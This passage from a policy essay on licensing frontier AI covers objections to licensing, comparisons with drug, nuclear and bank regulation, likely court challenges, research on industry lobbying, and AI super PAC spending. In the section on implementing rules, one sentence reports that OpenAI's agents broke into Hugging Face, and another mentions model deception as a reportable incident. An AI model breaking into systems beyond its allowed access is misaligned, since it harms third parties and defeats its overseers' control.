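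Critics also expect licensing to protect the leading companies, which can afford lawyers and testers. High thresholds partly address this concern, since no start-up is likely to reach the July bill's $10 billion spending threshold, although a firm growing towards it would face a sudden jump in costs. The more persistent problem is that a regulator gains its experience from the incumbents' models and may come to treat their methods as the only safe ones.

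Political abuse is a more serious objection, and the history of China's registration scheme shows how easily officials can add criteria about speech. A licensing requirement would let an administration punish an unfriendly company by not acting on its application. Supporters reply that the government already has such leverage through export law and uses it without public standards. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's current approach. A statute could improve on that approach by listing the dangers officials may consider, requiring written reasons and setting a deadline, but without those limits it would only make informal pressure legal.

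The hardest objection to answer is that Congress cannot fully control foreign and open-weight models. It can control what companies sell in the United States and punish American hosts, but it cannot stop someone in another country from publishing weights, or an attacker from using them. A licence would still cover the most capable hosted models and give defenders time to prepare before a similar open model appeared. That benefit depends on how long open models take to catch up. If they took only a few weeks, American users would get new models later and gain very little protection.

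### Medicines, nuclear plants and banks

Supporters of licensing often point to industries where it already works, and medicines are the closest example of approval before sale. The incentives are similar, because a drug company also profits from launching early and may not notice rare harms. Model tests are less like drug trials, which can estimate how often a drug causes liver damage because patients' bodies respond in broadly similar ways and do not try to misuse it. A model may also harm people who have never used it, and a label or prescription would not protect them. Drug regulation also suggests a way to reduce delays. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster.

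A nuclear accident, like a catastrophic use of AI, could injure people far from the company that caused it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant and keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site, much as the SAFE AI draft would place evaluators inside AI companies. But a reactor stays in one place and engineers understand the physics of how it fails, while an AI developer may change its product every few weeks. Opponents point out that the commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Licensing was only part of the reason, since high costs and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities. The comparison helps supporters less on liability, because in 1957 Congress limited what nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident so that private companies would be willing to build plants.

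Bank supervision is the closest parallel to the SAFE AI Act. Examiners work for long periods inside the largest banks, read confidential records and order changes without waiting for a failure, but they do not approve every new loan or product. This approach suits a technology that changes constantly, and an examiner who follows a model through training would learn far more than a tester who arrives four days before launch. But supervision does not guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Bank examiners also have agreed measures such as capital ratios, and nobody has an equivalent measure of an AI model's safety.

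### From a statute to working rules

If the July FRONTIER Act became law, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: what a safety framework must contain, how to license and oversee verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this authority "narrow," but the rules would determine most of what the law meant in practice. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries.

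The bill required notice and comment for every rule. A possible timetable would give officials 60 days to draft a proposal, 30 for the White House to review it, 45 for public comments and 45 to answer them and publish the final text. These steps would take all 180 days, while the office was also hiring its first staff. The 16 federal rules that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 took about four years on average. If the office missed the deadline, someone could sue to make it act, but companies would meanwhile have no detailed rules to follow. The office could try to skip notice and comment for "good cause", though courts generally do not accept a tight deadline alone as justification.

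The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds but not lower them. This seems backwards, because better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses dangerous models. To lower the thresholds, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for an amendment.

Companies' first lawsuits would probably be over definitions. The July bill makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident without defining the term. OpenAI's agents probably met any sensible definition when they broke into Hugging Face, but an agent that ignores one instruction may not. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A regulator's interpretation would therefore carry less weight than before, unless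 Congress clearly gave the regulator the job of defining the term.

The July bill could also lead to disputes over models that are no more dangerous than their rivals. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that a competitor's model already gives the public the same help, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5 in June. But the bill's exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. The government could reply that Congress did not want developers to excuse their models by pointing to others.

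Opponents might also argue that Congress had given the agency too much power. The Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. A power to block models that pose defined dangers to life or infrastructure would very likely meet that test. Courts are more suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping power based on vague or old wording, so Congress has good reason to state plainly that officials may refuse a release or limit the growth of capabilities. Government officials must also keep the final say over the private verifiers, so a law that let a private body veto a release on its own would be vulnerable in court.

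A law that let the AI regulator impose fines itself could be challenged in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. Congress could avoid a similar challenge by requiring the regulator to ask a federal court for penalties.

Free speech would probably be the hardest issue. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to decide quickly, go to court itself to justify a ban, and ensure a prompt ruling. If judges treated a model's release as speech, the MONITOR Act would need similar protections, and an approval process with no deadline would be hard to defend in court.

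The government would answer that it was regulating what a model can do, not what it expresses. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech while still allowing some regulation of its function. The government's argument is stronger for a model that breaks into networks by itself than for one that only explains how to do it. The argument would fail almost entirely if officials refused approval because of a model's political answers.

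Open-weight developers may have a better free speech claim than companies that host their models, because they publish something rather than sell a service. They would still face the argument that weights are closer to a working machine than to a book. A court fight over weights might end like a 1979 case in which a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A court order against a set of model weights would become just as pointless once somebody had posted a copy abroad.

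## What lobbying changes in the rules and in their enforcement

If Congress passes a licensing law, companies and campaigners will lobby the officials who write its detailed rules. US agencies have finished too few rules on frontier AI for anyone to measure how lobbying affects such rules. The Commerce Department, for example, never finalized the reporting rule it proposed in 2024. But political scientists have studied hundreds of federal rules on other subjects and found signs of influence before an agency publishes a proposal, during public comment, and during the final review at the White House budget office.

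### Private contacts before a proposal

Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied private conversations between officials and outsiders while agencies were still drafting rules. She chose 19 transport rules for which the agency had asked the public for ideas before writing a proposal, because the replies gave her a list of interested people. Her team tried to telephone 230 of them, and 133 took part. The team also recorded whether the agency then moved towards more or less regulation, and whether each person had wanted that change.

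About 40 percent of those who answered the question had spoken privately to officials. Yackee estimated that the chance of the rule moving the way a person wanted was 58 percent without such contact and 82 percent with it.

Of the people who never spoke to an official, 58 percent also got their way. Even if private contact caused the whole difference between the two groups, it would explain only 24 of every 82 successes among people who did speak to one, or about 29 percent. It may have caused less, since people who call officials may also be better informed or make more practical requests. The study recorded only the direction of a change, so a trivial concession counted as much as a large one.

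Businesses accounted for 31 percent of the people with private contacts. Campaigners, academics and other non-business groups made up about the same share, and the rest were mostly state transport officials. Of the three groups, businesses rated their own influence lowest.

Seven of the 19 rules never became final. On those, private contact raised the chance of success by 41 percentage points, compared with 18 points on the final rules. Seven rules are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that researchers who look only at final rules will miss some of lobbying's biggest successes.

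### Comments on a published proposal

Researchers can compare an agency's published proposal with the final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) did this for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final text, and that their influence grew as they supplied a larger share of the comments.

That sample is small and old, but studies with more recent data suggest the same. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues examined more than 260,000 comments about financial rules after the 2008 crisis and linked an organisation's wealth to its influence, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) reports that letters from listed companies received 70 percent more citations in final corporate governance rules than letters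 from academics. The companies' letters also led to more changes in the writer's favour, though only about one extra change for every three letters.

An agency's citation of a comment is, by itself, a poor measure of the comment's influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to show a court that they considered them.

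Comparing a proposed rule with the final rule does not reveal industry influence on the proposal itself. If an agency left something out of the proposal because it feared a fight with the industry, the two texts may be identical. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* discusses this problem.

### Meetings at the White House budget office

The budget office reviews important rules just before agencies issue them, and outsiders can ask for a meeting. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied the office on 126 of them. The researchers used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the text changed during review.

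The lobbied rules changed by 18 percent on average. Each extra meeting with only industry groups present was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change. In one case, a drug industry group asked to delay a rule affecting a widely used asthma medicine, and the final version allowed another year. No public interest group had lobbied on that rule.

Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect for meetings with only public interest groups present. The estimated effect was larger than for industry, at 5.0 points per meeting, but so uncertain that it could be due to chance. The result therefore does not show that officials ignored those groups. One likely reason for the uncertainty is that such meetings were rare. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, counted 65 percent of participants at the office's meetings as industry representatives and 12 percent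 as members of public interest groups.

The researchers claim an association but don't claim to have proved cause. Lobbyists may concentrate on rules that officials already want to change, although the statistical model adjusts for some of this. The software also measured only how much the text changed, so it can't show whether the rule became weaker.

### What researchers have found about AI policy

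For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions in early 2024. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. This definition excludes lobbying that improves a rule and bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence.

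Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the industry's influence. The experts feared weak rules, or none, more than strict rules that keep out new competitors. The table shows the channels of influence they named most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
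| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures reflect what experts noticed and don't measure the size of each channel's effect. The interviews also left out current employees of the developers. When asked what AI regulation was for, the experts named 14 different goals, so they could easily disagree about whether a particular rule served the public.

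Tran and colleagues tested a more specific worry, that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, by analysing 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Businesses were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work. These results give little support to the idea that AI companies dominate the public record with research, though the researchers could not see what companies told officials in private, and citation counts do not measure quality.

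*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate and avoiding or disputing existing laws. Companies and governments often justified them by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers call their study descriptive, and its findings partly reflect what journalists choose to report. They also count some behaviour that is not ordinarily called lobbying, such as breaking privacy law.

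### How companies gain influence

Expertise may be the most important channel of influence because officials depend on it. In the transport study, people with private contacts were 62 percent more likely than others to give officials wording for the rule. An agency with few AI specialists has good reason to accept such help, and the company that writes the first draft of a definition may keep an advantage through every later one.

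Private access to officials is most valuable when a decision is about to be made and rivals are absent, as in the calls to President Trump before the cancelled signing of 21 May. It also lets a company answer an official's doubts immediately, which it cannot do in a written comment.

Politicians cannot easily tell whether a threat to leave is a real plan or a bluff. Opponents of SB 1047 said it would drive talent from California, and European executives said the AI Act would damage the continent's competitiveness. Moving an office abroad would not free a developer from EU law if it still sold its models in Europe, so the more serious threat is to withhold a product. That threat is less credible in a large market because the company would lose more sales.

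Companies also pay for research. Birhane and colleagues describe joint university posts, industry-funded doctoral programmes and conference sponsorship. The money may affect which questions academics study, even if it doesn't change their findings. But a funded researcher who agrees with a company may have agreed with it before receiving the money, so funding alone is weak evidence of influence.

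### Lobbying and election money

The number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, but that total covers all their interests, including competition law and privacy.

By 2026 AI companies and investors were also spending heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes stricter regulation. NOTUS, a political news site, reported that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

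Its main opponent is Public First, which supports safety rules. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network's non-profit arm had more than $50 million. Anthropic, its only disclosed donor, had given $20 million. By July, groups focused on AI safety had still raised far less than the industry, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

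Both sides spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take direction from either side. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. Fortune's total for the race is higher, at $27 million, perhaps because it includes other pro-safety groups.

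Both networks otherwise did well in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, CNBC counted 25 who had won and two whose elections were still to come. Public First's candidates won 10 of their 11 races, losing only Bores's. These records are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because a group can improve its record by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

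The industry was more cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog said this broke disclosure rules.

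In November the AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they had backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an obvious interest in saying so, and Republicans lost ground generally that year. Still, neither side can claim that money reliably wins these races. The money may mainly affect politicians who have not yet taken a position and do not want millions of dollars spent against them, an effect that counting wins and losses would not reveal.

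### How to judge whether lobbying caused a change

A rule that suits a company is not enough to show that the company influenced it. Four checks help:

1. **Timing.** The request should come before the change, ideally with few other events between them.
2. **Match.** A specific request that appears in the text is better evidence than a general wish for lighter rules.
3. **Rival explanations.** Officials may have changed their minds because of a court ruling, an election, a new law elsewhere or a sound argument from someone else.
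4. **Failed requests.** If a company asked for ten things and got one, that success may be a coincidence.

The table applies these checks to one change in each of four texts.

| Change | Timing and match | Rival explanation | What failed | Evidence that lobbying caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: discrimination no longer a compulsory risk | After workshops with developers; fits a general wish for lighter duties | Some safety experts also wanted a short list | The same draft made outside testing stricter | Weak to moderate |
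| SB 1047: fines mostly limited to cases of actual harm | Weeks after Anthropic's letter, which asked for this | Other critics also wanted a milder bill | A smaller state board survived | Strong |
| RAISE Act: no ban on releasing dangerous models | After companies lobbied the governor | California had just passed a law without a ban | The 72-hour reporting deadline stayed | Moderate to strong |
| June order: 90 days cut to 30 | Within two weeks of calls to the president; companies wanted 14 | Trump already disliked regulation | The 14-day limit | Strong for industry as a whole, weak for any one caller |

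SB 1047 is the clearest case because Anthropic put its requests in a public letter. But the result was not necessarily regulatory capture. Anthropic thought the amended bill was worth having, and someone who thinks the original penalties were unfair could call the change an improvement.

The effect of lobbying on the EU code is less clear. Birhane and colleagues write that industry-influenced drafting diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The history of outside testing in the code does not fit that description. Companies probably had some influence, but they did not get what they wanted at every stage.

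### How wording limits enforcement

A company that fails to stop a law can still make it hard to enforce, for example by lobbying for narrow definitions. California's definition of a reportable deception by a model has three conditions, and officials have to prove all of them. If they had an 80 percent chance of proving each one, and the chances were independent, they would succeed only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A condition added late in drafting can therefore matter more than the main duty the law imposes.

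The choice between "shall" and "may" in a statute affects whether the public can force an agency to act. If a statute says that an agency "shall" test a model by a certain date, someone injured by its failure to do so may be able to sue, but if it says "may", officials can decline to test. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. "May" is sometimes the better word, because an agency that has to investigate everything cannot concentrate on the worst cases, but it leaves the public with little remedy if the agency does nothing.

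Without a right of access, officials depend on what companies choose to report about themselves. California, New York and Illinois can punish a false statement, but only if they find out it is false.

Late start dates help companies whose products change quickly. By one count from early 2026, developers released six models in three months. At that rate, they would release 36 during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI draft took effect. Companies need some time to comply, and regulators need time to hire. A law could give them that time by starting simple duties, such as reporting incidents, earlier than complex ones.

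Funding limits how far officials can use their powers. The EU's AI Office, for example, has wide powers but had only 38 people working on AI safety in July 2026. A legislature can pass a strict law and then underfund its enforcement, so companies that lose the argument over the text can still lobby for a smaller enforcement budget.

Finally, lobbyists can ask for a cap on fines. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, or about $1.14 million an hour. It could earn an extra $5 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model early. A fine outweighs that gain, on average, only if

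*q* × *F* > $5 million

where *F* is the fine and *q* is the chance that the company has to pay it.

| Rule | Maximum fine for a first violation | Time the developer takes to earn it | Chance of a fine needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, final version | $1 million | 53 minutes | Impossible; the gain exceeds the fine |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | 9 hours | More than 50% |
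| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $300 million | 11 days | More than 1.7% |

Under the final RAISE Act, the developer would gain $4 million by skipping the test, even if New York always caught and fined it. The original cap would have deterred it only if officials caught most violations, while a fine tied to turnover can work even if they catch few. The example leaves out damage to the company's reputation and further fines for repeat violations, both of which could make skipping the test a bad idea. But the lower cap agreed with the governor made enforcement depend much more on these other penalties.

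Some weak clauses have causes other than lobbying. Legislators may cap fines to protect smaller firms, or delay a duty because they do not yet know how companies should carry it out. The same four checks apply to these clauses as to any other change.

### The case for industry input

Companies often know things that drafters do not, so a regulator that refused to listen to them would make more mistakes. China's 2023 draft, for example, required all AI output to be true, and the May draft of the US order would have let officials test models that executives said might still be in training.

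Businesses cited fewer sources in their public comments than universities or civil society groups did, which complicates this defence. But much of a developer's expertise is unpublished, and an engineer can correct a drafting error without citing anything. Officials can test such a correction by asking for the data behind it and showing the claim to a competitor or an independent specialist.

Critics of regulation also warn of lobbying from outside the technology industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors, and that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press an AI regulator to protect their jobs from automation. This is a fair warning about a powerful central regulator, but a less persuasive reason to do without one, because the same groups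 can already lobby Congress and the states.

Safety groups lobby too, and in Bores's race they spent more than twice as much as their opponents. They can be wrong about the risks, and some depend on donors with interests of their own. Anthropic sells frontier models, and rules it already follows could cost its competitors more than it. Its support for a rule therefore does not prove that the rule serves the public.

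But lobbying by both sides seems better than lobbying by one, because the result for industry-only meetings suggests that companies gain when nobody is there to answer them. Haeder and Yackee expected officials to be more cautious when opposing groups both lobbied, since any concession would anger somebody. When they compared one-sided with mixed lobbying directly, however, they found no significant difference.

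### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Published drafts make influence easier to trace and give outsiders something specific to oppose. For example, after politicians protested about the third draft of the EU code, the final version restored some attention to fundamental rights. But in the 2006 study, businesses had more influence than other commenters even though every proposal was public. Publication helps people who have the time and knowledge to respond, and companies usually have more of both.

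**Contact logs** have a longer record. The White House budget office has had to log its meetings with outsiders since 1993. Haeder and Yackee's data all come from after that date, so industry could still gain from logged meetings. Their study can't show whether it would have gained more from secret ones. One benefit of the logs is that they made the study possible.

Murphy (2012), in *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency*, calls for agencies to be more open before they publish a proposed rule, when public interest groups may not know that drafting has begun. Yackee warns that this could make people less frank with officials. An agency could limit that risk by publishing the names, dates and subjects of meetings but not trade secrets or details of a model's weaknesses. The drawbacks seem small compared with letting companies shape a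 draft before anyone else knows it exists.

The evidence for **funding public interest participants** is promising but indirect. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of federal rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner, Barnes and Peters ask why public interest groups were so often absent. *Democratizing Rule Development* (2021) argues for including missing groups while officials are still drafting. In Yackee's survey, non-business participants who spoke privately to officials thought they had more influence than businesses did, which suggests access is worth having. None of this work tests whether paying groups to take part produces better rules.

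California's utilities regulator already pays consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. An AI regulator could do the same with fees from developers, as long as the developers had no say over who received the money. It should pay for specialists who can examine test methods and definitions. Paying for mass letter-writing would probably achieve less. Tran and colleagues cite research that found such campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules.

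When officials give **reasons for changes**, outsiders can check those reasons against the text. Love's findings show the weakness of this remedy, because an agency can answer a comment carefully and still ignore it. A short explanation of each important change would be more useful than a long reply to every comment. California's legislative committee gave such an explanation when it said that SB 53's authors had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. The White House did not explain in a comparable way why it cut the review period from 90 days to 30, so the public has had to rely mostly on unnamed officials.
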